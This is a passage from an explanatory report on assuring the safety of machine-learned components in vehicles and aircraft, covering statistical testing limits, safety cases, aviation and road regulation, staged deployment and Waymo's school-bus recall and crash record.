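If simulating a conflict takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers can simulate 30 million in three and a half days. Companies already simulate far more than they drive. By 2020, Waymo had simulated over 10 billion miles and driven over 20 million on public roads, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

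Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that, with that many runs, the main doubt is less about the statistics than about the test software and the "oracle", the part that decides whether each outcome was correct. Simulated images must also cause the same mistakes as real ones, simulated pedestrians must walk as real ones do, and each situation must come up as often as it does on Station Road.

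To validate the simulator, the builder can stage conflicts with dummies on a closed road, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the results case by case. Comparing only the overall miss rates isn't enough, since they could match even if the camera missed tall dummies on the road and short ones in the simulator. The builder should include conflicts in which the real camera missed the dummy, because a simulator that has reproduced only successful detections can't be relied on to predict misses.

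The 3/n rule also limits this validation. If 3,000 pairs of real and simulated conflicts agree, the simulator may still be wrong in one conflict out of 1,000. For example, a film of road salt might cover the lens in one conflict out of 1,000, and the shuttle might fail in 1 percent of those conflicts. The shuttle's failure rate would then be 10⁻⁵ per conflict, 100 times the target, and no amount of simulation would reveal it if the simulator leaves out the salt.

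Simulation is good for finding faults, comparing two versions of the software and ruling out frequent failures in the conditions it models. It can't show on its own that the 10⁻⁷ target is met. If a team reports a billion simulated miles but has no list of the real tests that its simulator predicted wrongly, it probably hasn't validated the simulator.

### Chosen scenarios and rare events

Testers can stage difficult conflicts instead of waiting for them. A person stepping out from behind a parked van might account for 2 percent of the shuttle's conflicts. If the shuttle passes 3,000 varied runs of this scenario, testers can infer that it fails in at most one in 1,000 such conflicts. The scenario then adds at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per conflict to the total, but this upper bound is still 200 times the target.

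Combining such results across a catalogue of scenarios assumes that the catalogue is complete and that someone knows how often each scenario occurs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that other researchers have called for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop such tests and estimating how much risk remains. Passing a scenario supports a claim about that scenario only, although a failure is strong evidence that something is wrong.

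Importance sampling takes this further. Testers simulate rare conflicts much more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. Say one conflict in 10,000 involves a pedestrian in dark clothes against a low sun. The team simulates 100,000 conflicts, makes half of them of this kind, and sees the shuttle fail in 100 of those 50,000, or 0.2 percent. Low sun therefore contributes

0.002 × 0.0001 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per conflict

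Ordinary sampling would have produced only one such failure in every 5 million simulated conflicts. The team's method produced them more often, and the results show that low sun alone takes the shuttle to twice its target failure rate.

The method assumes that the simulator is valid and that the figure of one in 10,000 is right. If low-sun conflicts are ten times as common, the failures they cause are too. The method also measures only dangers that the team already knows about. The shuttle never failed in the other 50,000 conflicts, but by the 3/n rule this only bounds the rate of all other failures at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per conflict, 600 times the target. A team that reports the low-sun estimate without this bound leaves out most of the uncertainty.

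### Crashes, near misses and takeovers

Another approach is to count crashes or injuries, which are more common than deaths. American drivers had about 174 reported crashes for every death in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet could show that its crash rate was no higher than that of American drivers by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash. Showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury. Showing a 20 percent improvement would take 65 million miles for crashes and 161 million for injuries. These distances are practical for a large fleet.

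Using crashes to predict deaths assumes that self-driving cars have about as many crashes per death as human drivers do, which may not be true. A car that avoids minor collisions but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at speed could halve the number of crashes and double the share that kill, so just as many people would die. Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles by 2015. Researchers who compared them with human drivers thought the cars might have fewer crashes that only damage property, but could not draw a conclusion about injuries or deaths.

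The shuttle could count near misses, such as when a pedestrian comes within a metre of its front bumper. To turn these into a rate of harm, the builder needs to know how many near misses occur for each harmful miss, and it can measure that ratio only after harmful misses have happened. Near misses are still useful as a warning, because a sudden rise can show that something has changed before anyone is hurt.

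Recording a safety monitor's failures properly takes work. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that either lets the vehicle continue or intervenes. If the vehicle brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In Salako and Muhammad's example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers, which a coarse log might record only as four failures. They found that even assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

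Takeovers by safety drivers are a popular measure of reliability because companies already record them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of reliability growth to 51 months of Waymo's records. In their longer 2020 study, they recommended using forecasts from such models for planning but not for safety claims. The number of takeovers can fall because the software has improved, but also because the cars drive on easier roads or the drivers have become complacent.

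### Counting what engineers knew before the test

The probability that the shuttle meets its target depends partly on how plausible the target was before the test, so a 95 percent bound doesn't mean that this probability is 95 percent. Bayesian inference accounts for the earlier plausibility by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. When a test produces few failures or none, the resulting probability depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify every detail of that shape.

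Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and the lowest failure rate a real vehicle could have. Many priors fit these statements, so the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result and reports the resulting confidence.

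If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on ε and the rest just above the limit p that the builder wants to claim. The number of hours needed to reach confidence c is then approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

For the shuttle, p is 10⁻⁷ and c is 95 percent. If the engineering goal is 10⁻⁸, the formula gives these test lengths:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
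|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 90 percent needs 8.3 million hours of testing instead of 30 million. One who starts at 95 percent needs no test, because the prior already contains the conclusion. With a floor of 10⁻¹¹, a single harmful miss raises the 8.3 million hours to about 100 million, because under the least favourable prior a good shuttle would almost never have missed.

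An approver therefore mainly needs to know where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects such data, or even counts how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Without such data, θ is an expert's opinion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, thought expert judgement would inevitably remain part of such arguments. The method at least makes that opinion explicit, so a reviewer can check how the claim changes if θ is 80 percent instead of 90.

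Assessors are more likely to assign a high θ to simple software, because engineers can verify it completely. Rushby describes an argument based on the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it never fails however long it runs. If a complex system fails in one demand out of 10,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that its simple monitor is imperfect, assessors can multiply the two and get 10⁻⁷. They couldn't multiply two ordinary failure rates, because these are seldom independent. The argument could work for a monitor that limits the shuttle's speed, but not for one that uses a laser scanner to find pedestrians. Heavy rain can blind the scanner, so that monitor is certainly imperfect.

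### Evidence from a growing fleet

Vehicles in service collect hours faster than a test programme can. This evidence is the most realistic, provided that the vehicles and their surroundings stay the same and that operators report every harmful miss. But the public bears the risk while the evidence is collected. Proving a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours without a harmful miss, and a fleet with that true rate will have three on average in that time.

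One way to limit the risk is to claim less at first. In Salako and Muhammad's method, confidence bootstrapping, safe operation so far supports a prediction for a limited period ahead, and that prediction determines the next stage of deployment. Ten shuttles running 12 hours a day operate for a total of 3,600 hours in a month. To keep the chance of a harmful miss in that month below 1 percent, their failure rate has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a limit 28 times as high as the target.

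Even that takes about 1.1 million failure-free hours under the 3/n rule, or 25 years for the ten shuttles. Nearly all the confidence in the early stages must therefore come from verification and earlier tests. The method limits how many people are at risk while the evidence is weak.

### After an update or in a new city

These calculations apply to one version of the system in one set of conditions. Daniels and Tudor write that any software change restarts the count, unless someone can justify why the earlier data still hold. If 1,000 shuttles run without pause and get new software every month, each version collects about 730,000 hours. Its best possible bound is then 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, 41 times the target, no matter how many years the fleet operates.

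Developers can fairly say that most updates make the system safer, but nobody knows in advance which ones don't. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that only long operation without trouble can give high confidence in a fix. They cite evidence that some large systems, after many years of repairs, reached a stage where the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

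Updating one part of a system can also weaken the evidence for parts that stay the same. Zhao and colleagues note that when the learned part of a vehicle changes, so does the set of failures that its safety systems have to catch. Suppose the old camera model missed one conflict in 1,000 and the scanner missed one in 1,000 of those, so that one conflict in a million got past both. A retrained model misses only one in 2,000, but more of its misses occur in heavy rain, and the unchanged scanner now misses one in 100 of them. As a result, five conflicts in a million get past both sensors, even though the camera model has improved.

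Using software in a new environment has a similar effect. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket accident as a warning, since it showed that a change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 could have catastrophic effects on software behaviour. Suppliers of industrial and railway equipment face this problem when they want to reuse a product with a good service record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) notes that most recent attempts to justify such reuse used elementary probability and led to very restrictive requirements.

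If a shuttle that has never driven on snow moves to a town where 5 percent of conflicts happen on snow, its record still covers the other 95 percent as long as they resemble earlier conflicts. Even if the builder allots all the failures the target permits to snow, the shuttle may fail in at most two in a million conflicts there. Showing this takes 1.5 million conflicts on snow without a failure, which is a twentieth of the original 30 million but still far more than a winter will provide.

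How much evidence carries over depends on what has changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes changes to the system, to its use and to the way testers judge its answers, and the same distinction applies to the shuttle. After a software update, the builder can still use its data on how often each kind of conflict occurs, but has to measure the miss rates again. If the shuttle moves to a new location, the builder needs new data on those frequencies and can reuse the miss rates only for familiar conditions. If the builder changes the definition of a miss, analysts have to recount the misses in the old recordings.

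Tracking by hand which evidence is outdated after a system change is error-prone. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes storing, with each piece of evidence, a list of the inputs that produced it and their versions. A program can then find every result that depends on an outdated input, such as a fault analysis based on tests of an older sensor. An engineer still has to judge whether the change matters.

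In practice, people negotiate over how much existing evidence they can reuse after a software change. Participants in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study, reported reusing as much as they could after minor changes. How much the evaluators accepted depended on the extent of the change, the time since the last evaluation and, in part, their trust in the vendor. Trust in the vendor is a poor guide for a learned component, because even a small retraining can change any of its answers.

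The builder can repeat tests with less work by saving the sensor data from every real conflict and running each new camera model on them. A run on 3,000 saved conflicts can confirm the limit of one in 1,000 again overnight, provided that nobody has used them for training or for choosing between models. No such shortcut exists for the whole shuttle. If the assessor was 95 percent confident in the old version and is 90 percent sure that the update did no harm, only about 86 percent confidence carries over to the new version, and a second such update reduces it to 77 percent. The builder should therefore group changes into fewer releases, leave the monitor alone where possible and decide in advance which changes require which tests.

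## Making the safety case and getting approval in civil aviation and transport

When the hospital shuttle's builder asks for permission to carry passengers, it has a hazard analysis, test results, proofs about the monitor and records of how its operators performed. None of these shows on its own that the shuttle is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that together they show the shuttle is safe enough for a stated use. The approver can then question each step of the builder's reasoning.

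### What a safety case contains

The claim specifies what is safe, under which conditions and to what degree. Evidence, such as test results and analyses, supports the claim, and the argument gives the reasons why that evidence is enough. Assumptions are what the argument relies on but does not prove. Doubts are reasons why the claim might still be false, each recorded with what the builder did about it. Builders are tempted to leave the doubts out, but a reviewer can use them to decide where to look first.

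A short safety case for the shuttle's camera model could start with the claim that version 4 of the model misses at most one conflict in 1,000 on the route between the station and the hospital, within the operational design domain (ODD). The argument is that this claim is true if four supporting claims are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is within the limit | Two misses in 7,800 recorded conflicts | The conflicts are independent and resemble future ones | Only 156 of them happened in fog |
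| The test counted every miss | A laser scanner recorded each conflict too | The scanner finds people whom the labellers overlooked | Heavy rain impairs both sensors |
| The onboard model answers as the tested one did | A comparison of both versions on every test image | The onboard software prepares images in the same way | The camera's supplier may change its software |
| The shuttle detects when it has left the ODD | Staged trials of the rain and light sensors | Every condition that matters has a sensor | No sensor measures dirt on the lens |

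Two misses in 7,800 conflicts give a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.8 in 1,000, which is within the limit. But even if the model missed nobody in the 156 foggy conflicts, the upper bound for fog alone would be 3/156, or 1.9 percent, 19 times the limit. The claim about the average holds because fog is rare on this route, but it gives little assurance that pedestrians are safe in fog.

The builder could change the claim by stopping the service in fog, the design by slowing the shuttle to 10 km/h, or the evidence by collecting data on about 3,000 conflicts in fog. If none of the doubts in a finished safety case led to such a change, its writers probably added the doubts at the end.

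This case covers only the camera. The whole shuttle, with its limit of 10⁻⁷ harmful misses an hour, needs a case of its own.

The alternative to a safety case is a checklist like DO-178C, where the regulator has settled most of the argument in advance and the applicant shows that it met each objective. A checklist is easier to inspect, and two inspectors will usually reach the same conclusion. It works less well for learned components because engineers don't yet agree on which objectives are sufficient. A safety case can accommodate a new method, but the applicant chooses the argument and can avoid the weak points.

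### How safety cases fail

Some safety cases rest on an assumption that nobody has tested, or that a test has contradicted. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The aircraft had conventional software that could push its nose down when a sensor failed, and the safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this test result.

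For the shuttle, the equivalent would be a claim that the remote operator responds within three seconds. A reviewer should ask for the measurements supporting that claim.

Evidence can also come from conditions that differ from those in the claim. Suppose the builder lowers the camera by 40 centimetres after the tests to make room for a destination sign. All 7,800 conflicts now show pedestrians from a height the shuttle no longer uses. The test report is still correct, so a reviewer who reads only the report will find nothing wrong. A reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the place, date, software version and equipment in each report with those in the claim.

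The Swiss company Daedalean is developing PilotEye, which uses neural networks to find other aircraft in camera images. Its chief executive told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that each camera keeps working effectively even when insects or dust cover part of the lens. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain, but its performance falls as visibility gets worse. Both statements can be true, but a safety case needs a more precise one, giving the visibility in metres below which the system misses too many aircraft.

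The third weakness is an assessor who depends on the developer. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the aircraft's safety case. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The company hired as independent adviser had supported the case without reading the reports behind it.

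A regulator's dependence on a developer can be subtler when a technology is new, since the developer may be the only one who understands it. EASA studied the use of neural networks in a joint project with Daedalean. Their March 2020 report introduced the W-shaped development process, and Daedalean is now seeking approval under guidance that grew out of this work. EASA could hardly have learned the subject without a developer's help, and the report is public. But a method that suits one company's product may overlook problems in others, so people with no stake in the method should also review it.

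For the shuttle, the town could choose the assessor and make the builder pay the fee. The assessor should be able to see the raw recordings, run its own tests and report to the town directly. In a paper for other regulators, EASA suggests that an authority ask what it can review itself and what may need independent assessment. Otherwise, an authority with no machine-learning staff will tend to review the quality of the documents.

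A fluent argument is also poor evidence that anyone has thought it through, because well-written documents are becoming easy to produce. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) lists safety cases among the documents that generative AI might write for the nuclear industry.

### Europe's proposed aviation rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. The proposal also rules out learning during operation in certified systems, but developers may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled, documented change.

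The ban on learning in service is easy to justify, because all the evidence in a safety case concerns a particular version of the model, and a model that keeps learning soon becomes a different version. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, reached the same conclusion for the nuclear industry. Approving a model that learns in service would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. However, a frozen model can't adapt when its surroundings change, so somebody has to notice when its performance gets worse.

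The limit on criticality is more open to dispute. It keeps learned components out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft until engineers have more experience with these components. But years of service in less critical functions, where errors do little harm and may go unreported, may not provide the evidence needed for a more critical one.

Besides objecting to the level of authority, the European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making people can't understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. Daedalean's chief executive concedes in AOPA's article that his product has too many parameters for a person to trace how they affect the output. Regulators have instead accepted, in principle, that evidence about the data, training and tests can partly replace an explanation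 of each answer.

NPA 2025-07 is not yet law. Ryan reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) said this was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's report. EASA also took comments until 12 August on the third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3. The concept paper helps applicants prepare, but meeting it does not entitle them to approval.

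Until the general rules are in force, regulators approve learned functions one project at a time. They can issue a special condition, which adds requirements for a design feature that the ordinary rules do not cover.

### What the FAA requires

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans but does not create binding requirements. A learned component therefore has to meet the same airworthiness rules as other equipment. In each project, the applicant and the agency agree on how to show that it does, as Collins Aerospace did for its altitude network.

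Like EASA, the FAA separates models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn. According to AOPA, it calls the first kind "machine-learned" and the second "machine-learning". Working project by project lets the FAA learn before it writes a rule, but it also means that a small company can't read in advance exactly what it will have to prove, and that outsiders rarely see what the agency accepted.

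### The first approvals in the air

A neural network has now passed certification for an airliner, though in a limited role. On 29 December 2025 the Brazilian regulator ANAC announced a special condition for neural networks and machine learning, linked to its approval of an Embraer runway alerting system. During landing, the system calculates whether the aircraft can stop on the runway and warns the pilots if it can't. ANAC places it at Level 1 because it does not control the aircraft.

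EASA has since approved the system for Embraer's E2 jets, according to *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026), published in July. The article mentions "predictive algorithms" but not neural networks, so it doesn't settle whether EASA approved the version with the networks. EASA very probably did, because the maker, the function and the order of approvals all match, and *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) had named runway alerting as the likely first use of AI under EASA's new rules.

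The approval is a precedent for the paperwork, but it is weaker evidence about harder uses of machine learning. Embraer used frozen multi-layer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. ANAC says they allow fast and accurate calculation with little memory and processing, which suggests that the networks do a calculation that engineers could also do by a slower method. If so, the developers could compute the right answer for any input, as with the altitude network and the ACAS X tables. There is no equivalent calculation for finding a pedestrian or a glider in a photograph.

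PilotEye does have to find gliders in photographs, and its approval has taken much longer. Its history also shows that forecasts of certification dates are unreliable.

| Date | Event or forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Avidyne, Daedalean's partner, applies to the FAA, with EASA validating the work in parallel |
| October 2024 | EASA's AI programme manager says its framework allows a first Level 1 certification in 2025 |
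| August 2025 | Daedalean's chief executive aims for certification by the end of the year |
| Later forecast | The EASA manager says an AI traffic-detection system could be certified early in 2026 |
| January 2026 | The defence and aerospace company Destinus completes its purchase of Daedalean |

The application date comes from Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. The two EASA forecasts come from Dubois (2024), *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, and CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Neither regulator appears to have announced a certification by the autumn of 2026, almost five years after the application.

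AOPA reported that PilotEye had passed two of its four audits and that the third was due to start in the summer of 2025. In the FAA's usual sequence, the first two audits cover plans and development, and the third covers verification. Verification is where a learned component differs most from ordinary software, so the first two audits may account for less than half of the difficulty. The makers are aiming for assurance level C, according to AIN's sponsored article *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025).

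The delay may have causes unrelated to safety. Aerospace Testing International reports that Daedalean will continue its civil work under its new owner, Destinus, but that Daedalean's former chief executive now runs Destinus's military programmes. A buyer who depends on such a product should plan for approval to come years late or not at all.

### Road vehicles

Countries that follow the United Nations' vehicle regulations approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and distance without the driver's attention, at up to 130 km/h. The benchmark for some of their reactions is a competent and careful human driver. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a much broader draft for automated driving systems and sent it to the responsible UN forum for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer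 manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after sale. UN vehicle regulations bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States has not joined the agreement behind them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds authorised vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and aims to make roads safer with them than without them. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. It commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies. These offences address the approver's dependence on the developer, because an approver can't ask for a test result that it doesn't know exists. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

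Under American federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The standards include no driving test for automated systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes, investigates defects and can order a recall.

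California also requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering vehicles to the public, and another state agency licenses paid passenger services. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with NHTSA. The permit system let the state take the cars off the road without first proving a defect.

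UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It lists topics that the case must address, including hazards that builders tend to forget, but sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't prescribe a technology. It also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold in service. For the shuttle, one indicator would be conflicts per hour, because the calculation fails if visiting hours bring more conflicts than the builder assumed.

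UL 4600 leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can follow it and still choose a weak safety target. Conformance means that a safety argument exists and somebody has checked it, but a buyer still has to read the argument's top claim to see what target the company chose.

### Railways and nuclear sites

Railways have used safety cases for decades. The European signalling standard EN 50129 requires one, and EU law requires an independent body to assess significant changes to the railway. A learned obstacle detector would have to go through the same process. The easiest way is to add it to a train that meets its safety requirements without it, and to let it only issue extra warnings. A detector that replaces the driver's lookout needs its own full safety case, because the signalling system does not detect a fallen tree or a person on the track.

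British nuclear sites offer a useful comparison because their operators can't run a plant without an adequate safety case. Adelard's 2026 report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees those sites, recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including the people in it, before those of the AI component. A model that predicts when a pump needs maintenance may require only modest evidence if inspectors check the pump anyway, but it requires far more if the operator cancels the inspections.

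The report presents this as a way to use AI whose reliability is still uncertain, where the rest of the plant can tolerate that uncertainty.

### How the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, which already have their own safety laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 of the Act creates this obligation for civil aviation, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response.

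The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic. Its requirements could therefore apply directly to some roadside equipment, such as a learned system that controls traffic lights.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. Neither date sets the deadline for makers of aircraft systems, which depends on when EASA's rules become binding. The Act will not specify the evidence these makers need.

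### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

Approval before sale can catch a missing hazard, an untested assumption or evidence from the wrong conditions before anyone is hurt, but not a rare failure that the tests were too short to reveal. It also depends on what the applicant discloses, as the 737 MAX showed. Recalls catch failures that nobody predicted, if they happen often enough to notice and companies report them.

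Suppose a fault in the shuttle kills someone once in a million hours of service, and investigators recognise the pattern after three deaths. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles running 12 hours a day would reach three deaths in about eight months. With ten shuttles, even the first death would take about 23 years on average. Recall works fastest where many people are exposed and hardly works for small fleets. An approver would have needed three million failure-free hours of testing to rule the fault out, so approval by testing might well have missed it too.

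The two systems also have different drawbacks. Approval delays useful products, favours companies that can pay for years of work without sales, and can delay repairs. If a regulator takes three months to review each new version, the shuttles must either stand idle during the review or keep running with a fault that the builder has already corrected. Under self-certification, much of the burden falls on the first people harmed.

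American carmakers have long defended self-certification because it lets them improve their vehicles without waiting for official approval. As with early release, their case is stronger on the road than in the air, where a delay leads to few deaths and an aircraft with a newly discovered fault can't pull over. Pilots defend official approval, and the European Cockpit Association wants AI systems to meet the same certification standards as any other system.

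For the shuttle, neither system is enough alone. The town should require an independently assessed safety case before the first passenger boards, because ten shuttles will never have enough accidents for recall to work. It should also make the permit conditional on reporting near misses and changed assumptions, and keep the power to suspend the service while it investigates.

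## Releasing in steps and correcting faults in service

When the hospital shuttle gets its permit, nobody yet knows from experience whether it meets its target of 10⁻⁷ harmful misses an hour. The town therefore has to attach conditions that continue after approval. These should specify where the service starts, what must happen before it grows, what the builder reports, how the builder changes the software and who can stop the shuttles. Waymo has the longest public record of operating under such conditions. Its robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers, but some faults have recurred after repairs.

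### A narrow start and written criteria for growth

A first release should limit the conditions as well as the number of vehicles. If the builder adds one new condition at a time, it knows where to look when near misses increase.

| Stage | What is new | What the builder must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One shuttle in dry daylight, with an attendant and no passengers | Conflicts per hour match the figure in the safety case |
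| 2 | Passengers | Hard stops are rare enough for frail passengers |
| 3 | Rain | The sensors miss no more in service than they did in staged trials |
| 4 | No attendant | Replays show that no harm would have followed without the attendants' interventions |
| 5 | Ten shuttles | The remote operator answers in time when several requests arrive together |

The builder should write these criteria before a stage begins, and count experience in the new condition rather than total hours. If it rains during a tenth of the service hours, one shuttle encounters about 1.2 conflicts a day in rain and would need almost seven years to encounter 3,000. Trials with dummies therefore have to supply most of the evidence for rain.

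Ten shuttles that each run 12 hours a day for a month have a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs on average once in 1,200 hours. A thousand shuttles on the same schedule would have the same chance of revealing one that occurs once in 120,000 hours. Each expansion therefore exposes rarer faults, and the builder should have engineers free to deal with them. The time of year also matters, since a stage that runs only in July will rarely encounter school buses.

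Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and offered rides in five cities by November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles extended Waymo's permit from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California. Waymo chose how quickly to expand within the permitted area. A year later the company was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

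### Drift and near misses

A frozen model can become less accurate because its surroundings change, which engineers call drift. On the shuttle's route, for example, a new hospital entrance might bring pedestrians out from behind a hedge. Harmful misses are far too rare for the builder to detect drift by counting them, so the builder has to track a more frequent event that tends to increase when they do.

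The builder could detect drift by counting how often the camera and the laser scanner disagree each week. Suppose there are normally 20 disagreements a week, varying at random, and the builder investigates whenever there are 34 or more. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in seven years. If drift raises the average to 30 a week, the count will reach 34 in about one week out of four, so the builder will notice after about a month on average. A pedestrian whom both sensors miss causes no disagreement, so the builder also needs to review near misses and complaints from bus drivers, passengers and hospital staff.

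The permit has to define a near miss, because companies may otherwise report only crashes and leave out cases such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus without touching anyone. Austin's school district documented 19 such violations by Waymos, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### How an update created the school-bus fault

Waymo explained the fault to the federal road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature that kept its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles had caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the bus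 still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's engineers had changed the part of the software that makes predictions, and a part they had not changed began to cause violations. Tests of the predictions alone might well have shown an improvement. Change control is meant to prevent such side effects. For every change, engineers identify which claims in the safety case depend on the changed part, repeat the tests behind those claims and keep the previous version ready to reinstall. The claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus depended on the predictions only through a feature with a different purpose, so the link was easy to overlook.

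The gradual rollout didn't reveal the fault either. Almost four weeks passed between the release and its broad deployment in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. Waymo found that event, which led to no citation, through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then the fault had led to 12 citations but no collisions. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

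The shuttle's builder can test a new camera model in shadow mode, where it processes live images but is not connected to the brakes. Engineers then review every case in which only one of the two models, new or current, detected a pedestrian. Shadow mode is less useful for software that decides how to drive, because engineers cannot see how traffic would have responded if the new version had, for example, set off earlier.

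### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Vehicles in crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
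| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo produced this analysis itself. Its crash counts come from reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the case numbers so that others can repeat the calculation. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), in which Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues analysed the first 56.7 million miles. They built the human benchmark in four steps:

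1. They took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used, without freeways.
2. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so a benchmark that counted crashes would have made human drivers look almost twice as safe.
3. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.
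4. They raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The last step is the most open to dispute. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags don't include this correction.

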